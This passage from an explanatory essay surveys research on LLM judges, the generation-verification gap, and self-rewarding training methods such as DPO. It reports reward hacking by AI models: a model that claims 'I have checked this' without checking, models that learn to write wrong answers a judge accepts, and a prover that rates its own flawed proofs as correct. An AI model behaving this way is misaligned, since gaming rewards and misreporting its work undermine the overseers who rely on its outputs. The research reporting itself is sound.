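A style cue can also be good evidence that an answer is right. If stronger models check their work more often, and checking prevents mistakes, an answer that includes a check is more likely to be right. A judge that uses this cue has learned something true about the answers it has seen, but the cue may become less reliable if training changes the answers.

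Suppose a strong model includes a check in 80% of its answers and a weak model does so in 20%. A judge chooses the answer with a check, and guesses if both or neither have one. Only the strong model's answer has a check in 64% of pairs, and only the weak model's does in 4%. The judge guesses on the remaining 32%, so it chooses the strong model's answer in 80% of comparisons and ranks the models correctly.

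Now suppose a developer trains the weak model on this judge's verdicts. The model learns to end every answer with "I have checked this", without checking anything. In 20% of pairs, only its answer now appears to have been checked, so the judge prefers it. In the other 80%, both answers do, and the judge guesses. The weak model therefore wins 60% of all pairs and ranks above the strong model, although its accuracy has not changed.

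The cue worked at first because models rarely mentioned checking their work unless they had done it. Training removes that connection by rewarding the words directly, which is a form of reward hacking. Dubois and colleagues warn of the same problem with length, which may predict people's preferences until developers start optimising for the benchmark. When they controlled for length, the models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models trained on preferences. This is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for long answers, but does not prove it.

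A judge's success at ranking existing models is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts would be safe to train on. The table lists what each explanation predicts, with real recognition of quality in the last row for comparison.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, formatting and tone | Padding or polishing an answer raises its win rate | Pad the worse answer, or estimate win rates at equal length | Large effects on some judges, but Dubois and colleagues found that the ranking of models survived length control |
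| Familiar text | The preference disappears when both answers are equally probable | Compare answers with equal perplexity | Wataoka and colleagues found an effect in small, older models; newer studies suggest it is only partial |
| Shared training data | The judge favours a related model over an equally strong unrelated one | Repeat the comparison with an unrelated judge | Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges favoured their students; the effect of a stronger teacher on a weak judge is untested |
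| Solving the problem again | The judge does no better than guessing on problems it cannot solve, and has no preference between two correct solutions | Separate the problems the judge can solve from those it cannot | Fits the majority-vote result of Stephan and colleagues, but judges also have preferences between correct solutions |
| A picture of capable models | The judge favours the stronger model even when it is wrong, and misjudges new kinds of model | Exchange the styles of the two models' answers | Fits the errors on the first reasoning models, but lacks a direct test |
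| Recognition of quality | The judge chooses the right answer whichever model wrote it | Compare right and wrong answers from one model | Weak for many older judges, much stronger for reasoning models on *JudgeBench* |

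## From ranking models to choosing among one's own answers

A judge can rank two models almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for choosing between two answers from the same model. The third and fourth premises of the argument depend on its ability to choose between such answers.

The judge discussed earlier picks the stronger of two models in 55% of independent comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, its expected number of correct picks is about three standard deviations above chance, so its majority verdict is correct with a probability of about 99.9%.

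Now suppose the judge is also 55% accurate when it compares a right and a wrong answer of its own, on a question it gets right half the time. If it writes two answers, both are right 25% of the time and exactly one is right 50% of the time. By the earlier formula, the answer it keeps is right in

25% + (0.55 × 50%) = 52.5%

of cases, compared with 50% for a single answer. A perfect judge would reach 75%.

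All 1,000 comparisons between the models help to settle which is stronger, whereas the judge has to choose between answers afresh for every question. A developer could spend about as many comparisons on a single question by holding a knockout tournament among 1,024 answers. If the judge stayed 55% accurate in all ten rounds, the winning answer would be right 73% of the time. In practice, its accuracy tends to fall, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones it tends to prefer. *Mind the Gap* tested shorter tournaments and found that the gain from each round generally shrank.

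### What repetition can and cannot fix

Asking the judge about the same pair many times and taking the majority verdict corrects random errors but not consistent ones. If each verdict independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 1,000 verdicts will be right about 99.9% of the time, and the kept answers will be right almost 75% of the time. But if the judge is always right on 55% of pairs and always wrong on the other 45%, it will give the same verdict all 1,000 times, and the kept answers will still be right 52.5% of the time.

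*Mind the Gap* measured how much verdicts vary by having Qwen1.5 72B write eight answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and give 64 verdicts on each answer. For most answers, the 64 verdicts hardly varied, so more votes from that judge would have helped little.

Judging errors matter less when ranking models than when choosing among one's own answers, because each comparison can use a different question. A judge that misreads one geometry problem will misread it every time, but over 1,000 problems such mistakes may largely cancel out, unless most of them favour the same model.

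### Defining the gap

*Mind the Gap* gives a formal definition of the generation-verification gap. Let *f* be the model that writes the answers and *g* the judge, which may be the same model. On question *x*, *f* writes answer *y* with probability *f*(*y* | *x*). The judge scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight *w*(*x*, *y*), for example 1 for a score of at least 8 out of 10 and 0 for anything lower. The reweighted model *f*[*w*] gives each answer with a probability proportional to

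*f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*x*, *y*).

If *J* stands for average accuracy over all questions, then

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*]) − *J*(*f*).

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to one question and 50 are right. It then judges these answers and keeps 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 it keeps, 66.7% are right, compared with 50% of the original 100, so the gap on this question is 16.7 points. On any single question, the gap is positive exactly when the model gives right answers more weight on average than wrong ones.

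The reweighting takes place within each question, so a judge can't produce a positive gap just by recognising which questions are hard. Such a judge might give every answer to a hard question the same low score and every answer to an easy question the same high score. Its scores would predict correctness well over the whole set, but the gap would be zero because they wouldn't distinguish between answers to the same question.

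A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. *Mind the Gap* therefore also uses a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question and averages the results. In the example above, the model gains 16.7 of a possible 50 points, so its relative gap is one third.

### How the gap changes with size

To measure the gap, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question and collected one verdict on each answer. On GSM8K they tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, because that training might already include practice at checking answers.

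The researchers tried several kinds of verdict. In one, the score was the probability that the model's next word would be "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In others, the model first wrote out its reasoning, then gave either a score out of 10 or a verdict of right or wrong. The table shows the results for the Qwen1.5 models when the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
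|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The gap stays at about two points from 4 billion parameters upwards. The relative gap grows, because the larger models make a similar gain with less room for improvement. *Mind the Gap* reports that this relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, at least for some kinds of verdict, although the 7-billion model here falls below the smaller one. The trend is less certain for the assistant models people use, and was absent from two of the three families the researchers checked.

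The effect of filtering also depends heavily on the kind of verdict. With one rule based on the probability of "Correct", filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen1.5 7B by 7.4 points and lowered that of the 14B version by 5.6. The paper describes the smallest models as unable to improve themselves with nearly any method, but its full results show that Qwen2 0.5B gained 4.6 points under one probability-based rule and lost 6.6 under another. Without known answers to check against, a developer could not tell which rule to trust.

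Verdicts reached through written reasoning were more stable, and combining different kinds of verdict improved results further. Qwen2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with any one of three kinds of verdict, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The prompts led to partly different mistakes, so combining them removed some errors that repeating one prompt would have left.

### Tasks where the gap disappears

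On 3,610 trivia questions, nearly every model had a gap of less than one point in either direction, and the few larger gaps were negative. Qwen2 72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering changed this by at most 0.3 points. *Mind the Gap* explains that a model needs the same knowledge to give a fact as to check it. These trials used only the probability of "Correct", the less stable kind of verdict, so a better method might have found a small gap.

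Sudoku should be the opposite case, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 1.7% to about 7%. Most other models gained almost nothing, and Llama 3 70B lost 0.8 points. These models could improve their own answers to school mathematics, even though checking is not as much easier than solving there. A computer program can check a sudoku grid quickly, but the models may not be able to do it well. The researchers suspect that training data contains many worked checks of mathematics and few of sudoku.

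### Recognising a fact that the model cannot recall

The pattern appears to be different for facts. *The Future of Facts* trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. At some stages, their judgments were well above chance, but they almost never produced the right answer. This gap shrank with further training and in most cases closed.

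The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with real facts from 2002 to 2024. For events with little written coverage, such as old lottery draws, the models could neither recall nor recognise the right numbers. They could do both for well-covered events, such as recent share prices. For events with intermediate coverage, they were better at recognising the right numbers than at recalling them.

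The two studies are compatible because they take the wrong answers from different places. *The Future of Facts* supplied both the right answer and a wrong alternative. A model that trains on its own verdicts has to find the right answer among its own samples, where the wrong answers are ones it was likely to generate. Suppose it gives the right cure once in 1,000 attempts, accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. From 1,000 samples it would accept, on average, 0.9 right answers and 99.9 wrong ones, so under 1% of the accepted answers would be right.

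Choosing among its own answers may be more promising for facts a model has half forgotten. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to give the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. If a model still gives the right answer in one sample out of five, its ability to recognise that answer could help to select it.

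The models also had trouble judging answers when the facts had changed. After training on a new answer to an old question, they gave the new answer, but as judges they often accepted both the old answer and the new one. A judge that accepts both can't be used to choose the current one.

### Evidence that models choose badly among their own answers

Jiang and colleagues ran an early direct test of the fourth premise in 2024. Each of 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, wrote several answers to each question and then picked the best. The researchers compared that choice with a random draw from the same answers, on tasks covering mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random draw, and sometimes it was worse. On GSM8K, the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 36.6% with its own choices but would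 have scored 42.5% with random draws.

The strongest models made small gains on nearly every task, and a result that is not statistically significant does not prove there was no gain. The numbers are also closer to those in *Mind the Gap* than the two papers' conclusions suggest. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama 3 70B gained 1.1 points in this study and 1.4 to 5.1 points in *Mind the Gap*, depending on the kind of verdict. All these models are now old.

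A further experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps explain the poor choices. They replaced the models' wrong answers with ones that were easier to reject, for example by multiplying or dividing a wrong number by 100. Every model they tested then chose better in mathematics. The models had some ability to reject bad answers, but their own were too plausible for this ability to help much.

*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) tested two models on questions about passages they were given, so that neither answering nor judging depended on what they had memorised. Each model answered and then judged its own answer. On three of the four sets of questions, the models were more accurate at answering than at judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The models' attention, the weight they place on each part of their input, may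 explain why judging was usually less accurate. While judging, they placed three to five times less attention on the passage than while answering, and very little on the answer they were judging.

This result challenges the idea that judging is always easier, but it does not rule out a useful gap. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 80 are right. As judge, it accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Only 70 of its 100 verdicts are correct, so it is worse at judging than at answering. Yet 60 of the 70 answers it accepts are right, which is 86%, compared with 80% of all its answers. The gap depends on whether the model accepts its right answers at a higher rate than its wrong ones, which cannot be determined from the two accuracy figures alone.

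The repair study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, comes closer to testing a recent model on its own answers. The researchers planted errors, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests. The earlier figures, 87.7% where the judge could make the repair unaided and 72.2% where it needed feedback, came from Gemini 3 Flash judging repairs by the smaller Qwen3 8B.

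The researchers also tested pairs of answers written by Gemini 3 Flash in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger judge, preferred the repaired answer in 54.6% of 205 such pairs, compared with 80.9% for pairs written by Qwen3 8B. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well when it judged its own pairs. So on requests where Gemini 3 Flash needed feedback to fix the error, it was noticeably less accurate at judging its own answers than at judging a smaller model's.

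The 54.6% is not quite comparable with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because the judge could declare a tie and a tie counted as a failure. Another model decided whether each repair had worked, although its decisions agreed well with people's on a sample of 94. The pairs were also hard, because they came only from requests that Gemini 3 Flash had failed without feedback, but these are the cases where a model has the most to gain from a good judge.

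### Adding a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic could help a weaker judge by pointing out mistakes, as in Leike's example of the bug. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then read everything and decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers using only the first model's arguments, a setup called consultancy.

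The tasks were 976 programming problems with test suites and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Both have ground truth, which the judges did not see.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves of everything. For verdicts of "correct", the F1 score is

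2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a miss is a right answer that it rejects. Verdicts of "incorrect" have their own F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 70%. Its two F1 scores are 82% and zero, which gives a macro-F1 of only 41%.

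The table shows the change in macro-F1 when a critic joined the discussion. The solve rates are the shares of problems that the stronger model and the judge each solved alone.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solve rates | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
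| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. Accepting wrong answers matters most in training, where it rewards the model for writing them.

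The critic did not help in the other two pairings, apparently for two reasons. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20b tested the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking whether it was true. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairings it is still a hypothesis and needs to be tested on new ones.

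Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and verdicts with and without them agreed 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second independent advocate for the answer did not close the gap either.

In the pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The judge had therefore acquired roughly the information the stronger model had, much as the imagined chess judge relied on someone else's explanation. This could help supervise a strong model, but it does not show that the weaker model could choose better among its own answers.

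The critics' results are more relevant to the fourth premise, because each critic judged an answer by a copy of itself. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and were right 76% to 91% of the time about whether an answer was correct. Accepting every answer would have been right only about as often as the models solved the problems, so these models could detect many of their own failures. However, the critics had only one answer to judge for each problem, so some of their success may have come from recognising which problems were too hard. That would not help a model choose between two attempts at the same problem.

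### Why a gap between models need not exist within one

Even a model that judges answers perfectly may be unable to improve its own by choosing among them. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model always gets the same 60 right and the same 40 wrong, while a stronger model gets those 60 and 30 others right. A perfect judge choosing between the two models' answers would pick the stronger model's on those 30 questions, raising accuracy from 60% to 90%. If the judge chose between two of the weaker model's answers, accuracy would stay at 60%, because on every question both would be right or both would be wrong.

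Real models vary from one attempt to the next, so this first obstacle rarely prevents all improvement. The second is that a model has difficulty detecting its own mistakes. *Mind the Gap* also had models judge one another's answers, and found that the gap grew as the judge got larger and shrank as the model that wrote the answers got larger. A judge that usefully filters a smaller model's answers may therefore gain little from filtering its own, and a judge smaller than the writer could not be relied on to produce any gain.

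A usable gap requires a task that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and whose answers it can check without simply repeating the reasoning that produced them. School mathematics meets both conditions for medium and large models, though filtering usually adds only a few points. Small sudoku puzzles met them for a few of the largest models in *Mind the Gap*, with much bigger gains. Code and grid puzzles look promising for 2026 models, but the debate study did not test choosing among several answers to the same problem. Simple recall offers almost no gain, except perhaps for facts that a model has partly forgotten.

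Open-ended writing is the hardest case to assess, because measuring a gap requires an accuracy, *J*, and an essay or a story has no answer key from which to calculate one. *The Future of Facts* treats judgements of taste as a separate kind of gap. Its example is a model that prefers a stronger model's outputs to its own but cannot match them. The argument for self-improvement starts from this observation.

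## Training a model on its own verdicts

Picking the best of several answers improves one reply but doesn't change the model. The fifth premise requires training on those picks to improve the model's answers even when it writes only one.

### One round of training

The method that Yuan and colleagues published in 2024 is a simple example. Each round has four steps before the model changes:

1. A language model writes new requests, imitating examples that people wrote.
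2. The model in training writes four answers to each request, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers average the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.

The researchers then adjust the model so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The adjusted model writes and judges the answers for the next round. The first set contained 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

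The scoring prompt made a large difference. Before any training as a judge, the model ordered pairs of answers as people had 65.1% of the time when the prompt told it to award a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. When the prompt instead described five grades to choose from, the model agreed with people 26.6% of the time. Training on pairs of answers also mattered, as training only on high-scoring answers did not help.

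### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method that Yuan and colleagues used to adjust the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives each pair a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*w* | *x*) / π₀(*w* | *x*)] − β log[π(*l* | *x*) / π₀(*l* | *x*)]).

The symbols have these meanings:

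- *x* is the request, *w* is the winning answer and *l* is the losing answer.
- π(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training would write *w* in reply to *x*.
- π₀(*w* | *x*) is the same probability for a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training.
- β is a positive number that controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference copy. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
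- σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing one. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

The function σ is the one in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO in effect rates each answer by how much training has raised its probability, and fits those ratings to the verdicts. Pairs that the ratings put in the wrong order have more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

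The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so it can fall even when the winning answer becomes less likely, as long as the losing answer becomes less likely faster. The loss also doesn't measure correctness, so if the judge picks a wrong answer as the winner, DPO favours it just as it would a right one.

### The judge's score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each one earns a reward. Here the reward is the judge's score, *r*(*x*, *y*), for answer *y* to request *x*. A common version of the method tries to maximise

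average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fixed copy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The best solution to this problem has an exact form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

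π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

This solution is the reweighted model from *Mind the Gap*, with exp(*r*/β) as the weight. The generation-verification gap for that weight is therefore the accuracy that training would gain if it reached the solution exactly. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula, so the two methods share a target when the judge's preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model.

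Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and its judge scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. If β is 0.5, training would ideally produce a model that answers correctly 88% of the time. If the judge reverses the scores, the figure is 12%. For a question that the model gets right only 1% of the time, even the perfect judge raises the figure to just 7%.

Actual training can fall short of this target if it stops early or goes wrong. It can also exceed the target, because what a model learns from one question may help it answer others, an effect that reweighting the answers to each question separately cannot produce.

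The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives a version that compares several answers to the same request. For each answer, the loss is

(*r* − *r̄* − τ log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_old(*y* | *x*)])²,

where *r* is the answer's reward, *r̄* is the average reward for the group, π_old is the model that wrote the answers, and τ plays the same part as β. The loss is zero when the logarithm equals (*r* − *r̄*)/τ. With τ at 0.5, an answer that scores 0.5 above the average should become about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores 0.5 below should become 0.37 times as likely. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, the loss gives the model no reason to change. A judge that can recognise hard questions but can't tell good answers from bad ones is therefore no use here either.

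### Self-rewarding models in 2024

The early results come from models that are now old. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, then ran two rounds of training on the model's own verdicts. The table compares the model before these two rounds with the model after each one.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Agreement with human rankings | Relative length of answers |
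|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 9.9% | 60.3% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 59.3% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 57.7% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The largest gain was in win rates, which were based on GPT-4's judgments. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written which, and they too preferred the later versions. However, the model did not improve on tasks with answer keys. Its accuracy fell slightly in school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions.

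Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training requests had little to do with those tasks. The result may therefore be a better conversational partner with about the same knowledge, which would be useful but doesn't support premise 5 as stated. The longer answers may also have influenced GPT-4.

Human-ranked judging examples contributed more than self-training to the last row's 81.7% agreement with human rankings. They raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then added three points.

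In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the model's judging as well as its answers. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each request and scored each answer 11 times. It then took the answer whose scores varied most, compared its written judgements of that answer in pairs, and decided which were more accurate. The best and worst judgements formed a training pair, as did the best and worst answers.

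To keep answers from growing longer, they also changed how they chose the winning and losing answers. In the last round, if the scores for one request ran from 3 to 5, they treated every answer above 4.2 as about equally good and chose the shortest of these as the winner. The loser was the longest answer scoring below 3.8.

The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 25.5% after initial training on human-ranked examples, then to 39.4% after four rounds. The same procedure without judge training reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. These figures, too, are based on GPT-4's verdicts. Mathematics was among the categories that improved only slightly.

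The model soon became biased towards high scores as it was trained to judge. When it compared two of its judgements that gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after a round of training. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from very good ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge in only the first two rounds.

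In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained only the judge, using pairs of answers labelled without asking people which was better. Another model, Mixtral, answered a request, then altered the request slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version. The second answer should be a poor answer to the original request, so the first was the intended winner. The judge, Llama 3 70B, wrote up to 15 verdicts on each pair, and the researchers trained it on one that picked the intended winner.

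Over five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, but people agree with one another slightly more often than that on MT-Bench, so there was little room to improve. Unlike the win rates above, neither test used another model's verdicts as the standard.

On RewardBench, scores rose by 25 points for difficult conversations and 22 for safety, but by only 2.5 for reasoning, even though the researchers had selected requests that called for reasoning. This may be because training on good answers to different questions mostly teaches a judge to notice irrelevance. A model's own wrong answers usually address the right question but contain a mistake in the working.

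### Tasks with checkable answers

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* is closer to a direct test of premise 5, because its tasks have ground truth, which the researchers used to measure the results. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, with a fixed copy of the same model marking each answer right or wrong without seeing a solution.

One task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one answer is (7 × 3) − 2. The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted (reward hacking). With the fourth, most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

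The judge's verdicts were the only reward in that successful run, but ground truth had helped make it possible. The researchers had revised the prompt so that the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and they needed ground truth to count those. Without it, a developer might have chosen any of the four prompts.

The other main task was integration, a part of calculus. Qwen trained on 9,000 generated variants of questions from the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Its score on the exam rose by 8 percentage points to 43%. A computer algebra program checked answers during the training run, and people marked the final answers so that better formatting alone would not raise the score.

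The gain is real when measured against correct answers, and the reward used neither known answers nor a stronger model. But it is small, since 8 percentage points on a 20-question exam is fewer than two questions. The practice problems were also variants of the exam questions, so the gain may not extend to other integrals.

On a simpler set of integrals, Qwen started at 54% accuracy after allowing for formatting, and its judge wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers at rates of about 10% each. If the judge accepted 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, about 91% of the accepted answers would initially be right. The model improved, although the judge gradually accepted more wrong answers during training.

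Other systems, such as *Critique-GRPO* (2025), combine written critiques with a separate numerical reward. When the model wrote its own critiques, its average first-attempt success rate was 4.5% higher than with a comparable method without critiques. This suggests that self-criticism can improve on numerical rewards alone, but not that it could replace them.

### Models that grade their own proofs

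An answer key can't show whether a proof is sound, because a model may reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a judge to score proofs and used the scores as the reward.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. A model called the verifier was then trained to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score and *s*′ was the predicted score.

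With that reward alone, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's criticisms too, and the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. The researchers multiplied the two rewards, so a correct score with invented faults earned little.

The researchers then trained a model to write proofs, starting from a copy of the verifier. Before they rewarded it for honest self-assessment, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. This is a clear case in which premise 4 fails without special training. The researchers required an assessment after each proof and set the reward, for output in the right format, to

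0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the predicted score) × (quality of the criticism).

A sound proof with a perfect assessment earns a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the model rates it complete, but 0.24 if the model identifies the flaws and scores it 0. The model therefore gets the highest reward by finding and correcting its mistakes before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, models supplied all the labels. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and further checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. If these checks confirmed enough of the harshest reviews, the proof received the score those reviews gave. If they confirmed no faults, it received a score of 1. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

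If the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting an error on each attempt, it would detect that error at least once in 64 independent attempts 99.9% of the time, but repetition doesn't help with errors the verifier can never detect.

Mathematicians marked the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The marks show that the whole system worked, but not how much of its success came from training and how much from the extensive search.

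A model judge scored some of the other results. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition, the researchers' own verifier scored the new model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is weaker evidence than the mathematicians' marks because the verifier's standards had also shaped the model's training.

### Models that grade their own writing

Kimi K2's developers used self-judging for creative writing and open-ended questions. The model wrote several responses to a request and compared them in pairs against written criteria, and the resulting ranking determined the reward. Some criteria described the qualities the developers wanted, some discouraged reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

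The developers first used existing preference data to teach the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept training it as a judge on its own answers to tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics and code. They expected this to improve its judgement of writing too.

That step depends on skills carrying over between kinds of task. Practice at spotting faulty calculations might help a model notice a contradiction in an essay, but it is less clear why it would help the model recognise a dull story. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* credits the approach with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. But the model also trained on test suites, answer keys and hand-selected examples, so its overall performance can't show how much the self-judging contributed.

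### What came from outside the model

The table lists the main outside help each system received. Each system also started with a model trained on large amounts of human text.

| System | Outside information | Who or what measured the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Human-written answers and rankings; Claude 2's verdicts helped decide when to stop training | Mainly GPT-4; answer keys showed no gain from self-training |
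| Wu and colleagues | Human-ranked examples of judging | Mainly GPT-4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Human-written requests; answers and first-round verdicts from Mixtral | Labelled pairs and human preferences |
| *Self Rewarding Self Improving* | Exam questions; a program that helped in choosing the judge's prompt | Programs and people checking answers |
| Shao and colleagues | Contest problems; experts' scores for proofs and criticisms | Experts for the contests, the system's own verifier for some comparisons |
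| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Preference data, human criteria and tasks with ground truth | General benchmarks, which do not isolate self-judging |

The integration experiment comes closest to narrow self-improvement, and its gain was modest. The most impressive results, in proof writing, relied on experts to teach the model what a good proof looks like. The model's later verdicts still had some value, because it applied the experts' standards to many proofs that they never marked. But those verdicts did not come only from the model's ability to write proofs.

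More recent systems that seem to improve themselves may also rely on outside information. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic advises a model while both learn, but the critic's prompt includes the task's official final score. *CARE* (2026) describes its customer-service system as recursive self-improvement, although an outside frontier model analyses the failures and helps construct the repairs. Its developers suggest that the trained model could eventually propose its own repairs, but they would keep the checking external because it has to be independent of that model.

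### Learning from a weaker model

A model trained on a weaker model's labels can also outperform that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a future in which people would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

They first trained a small model on a task with ground truth, then had it label new examples. A much larger model trained on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained the larger model on ground truth to find the best score it could be expected to reach. They measured success by

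performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on ground truth. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or applying common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size.

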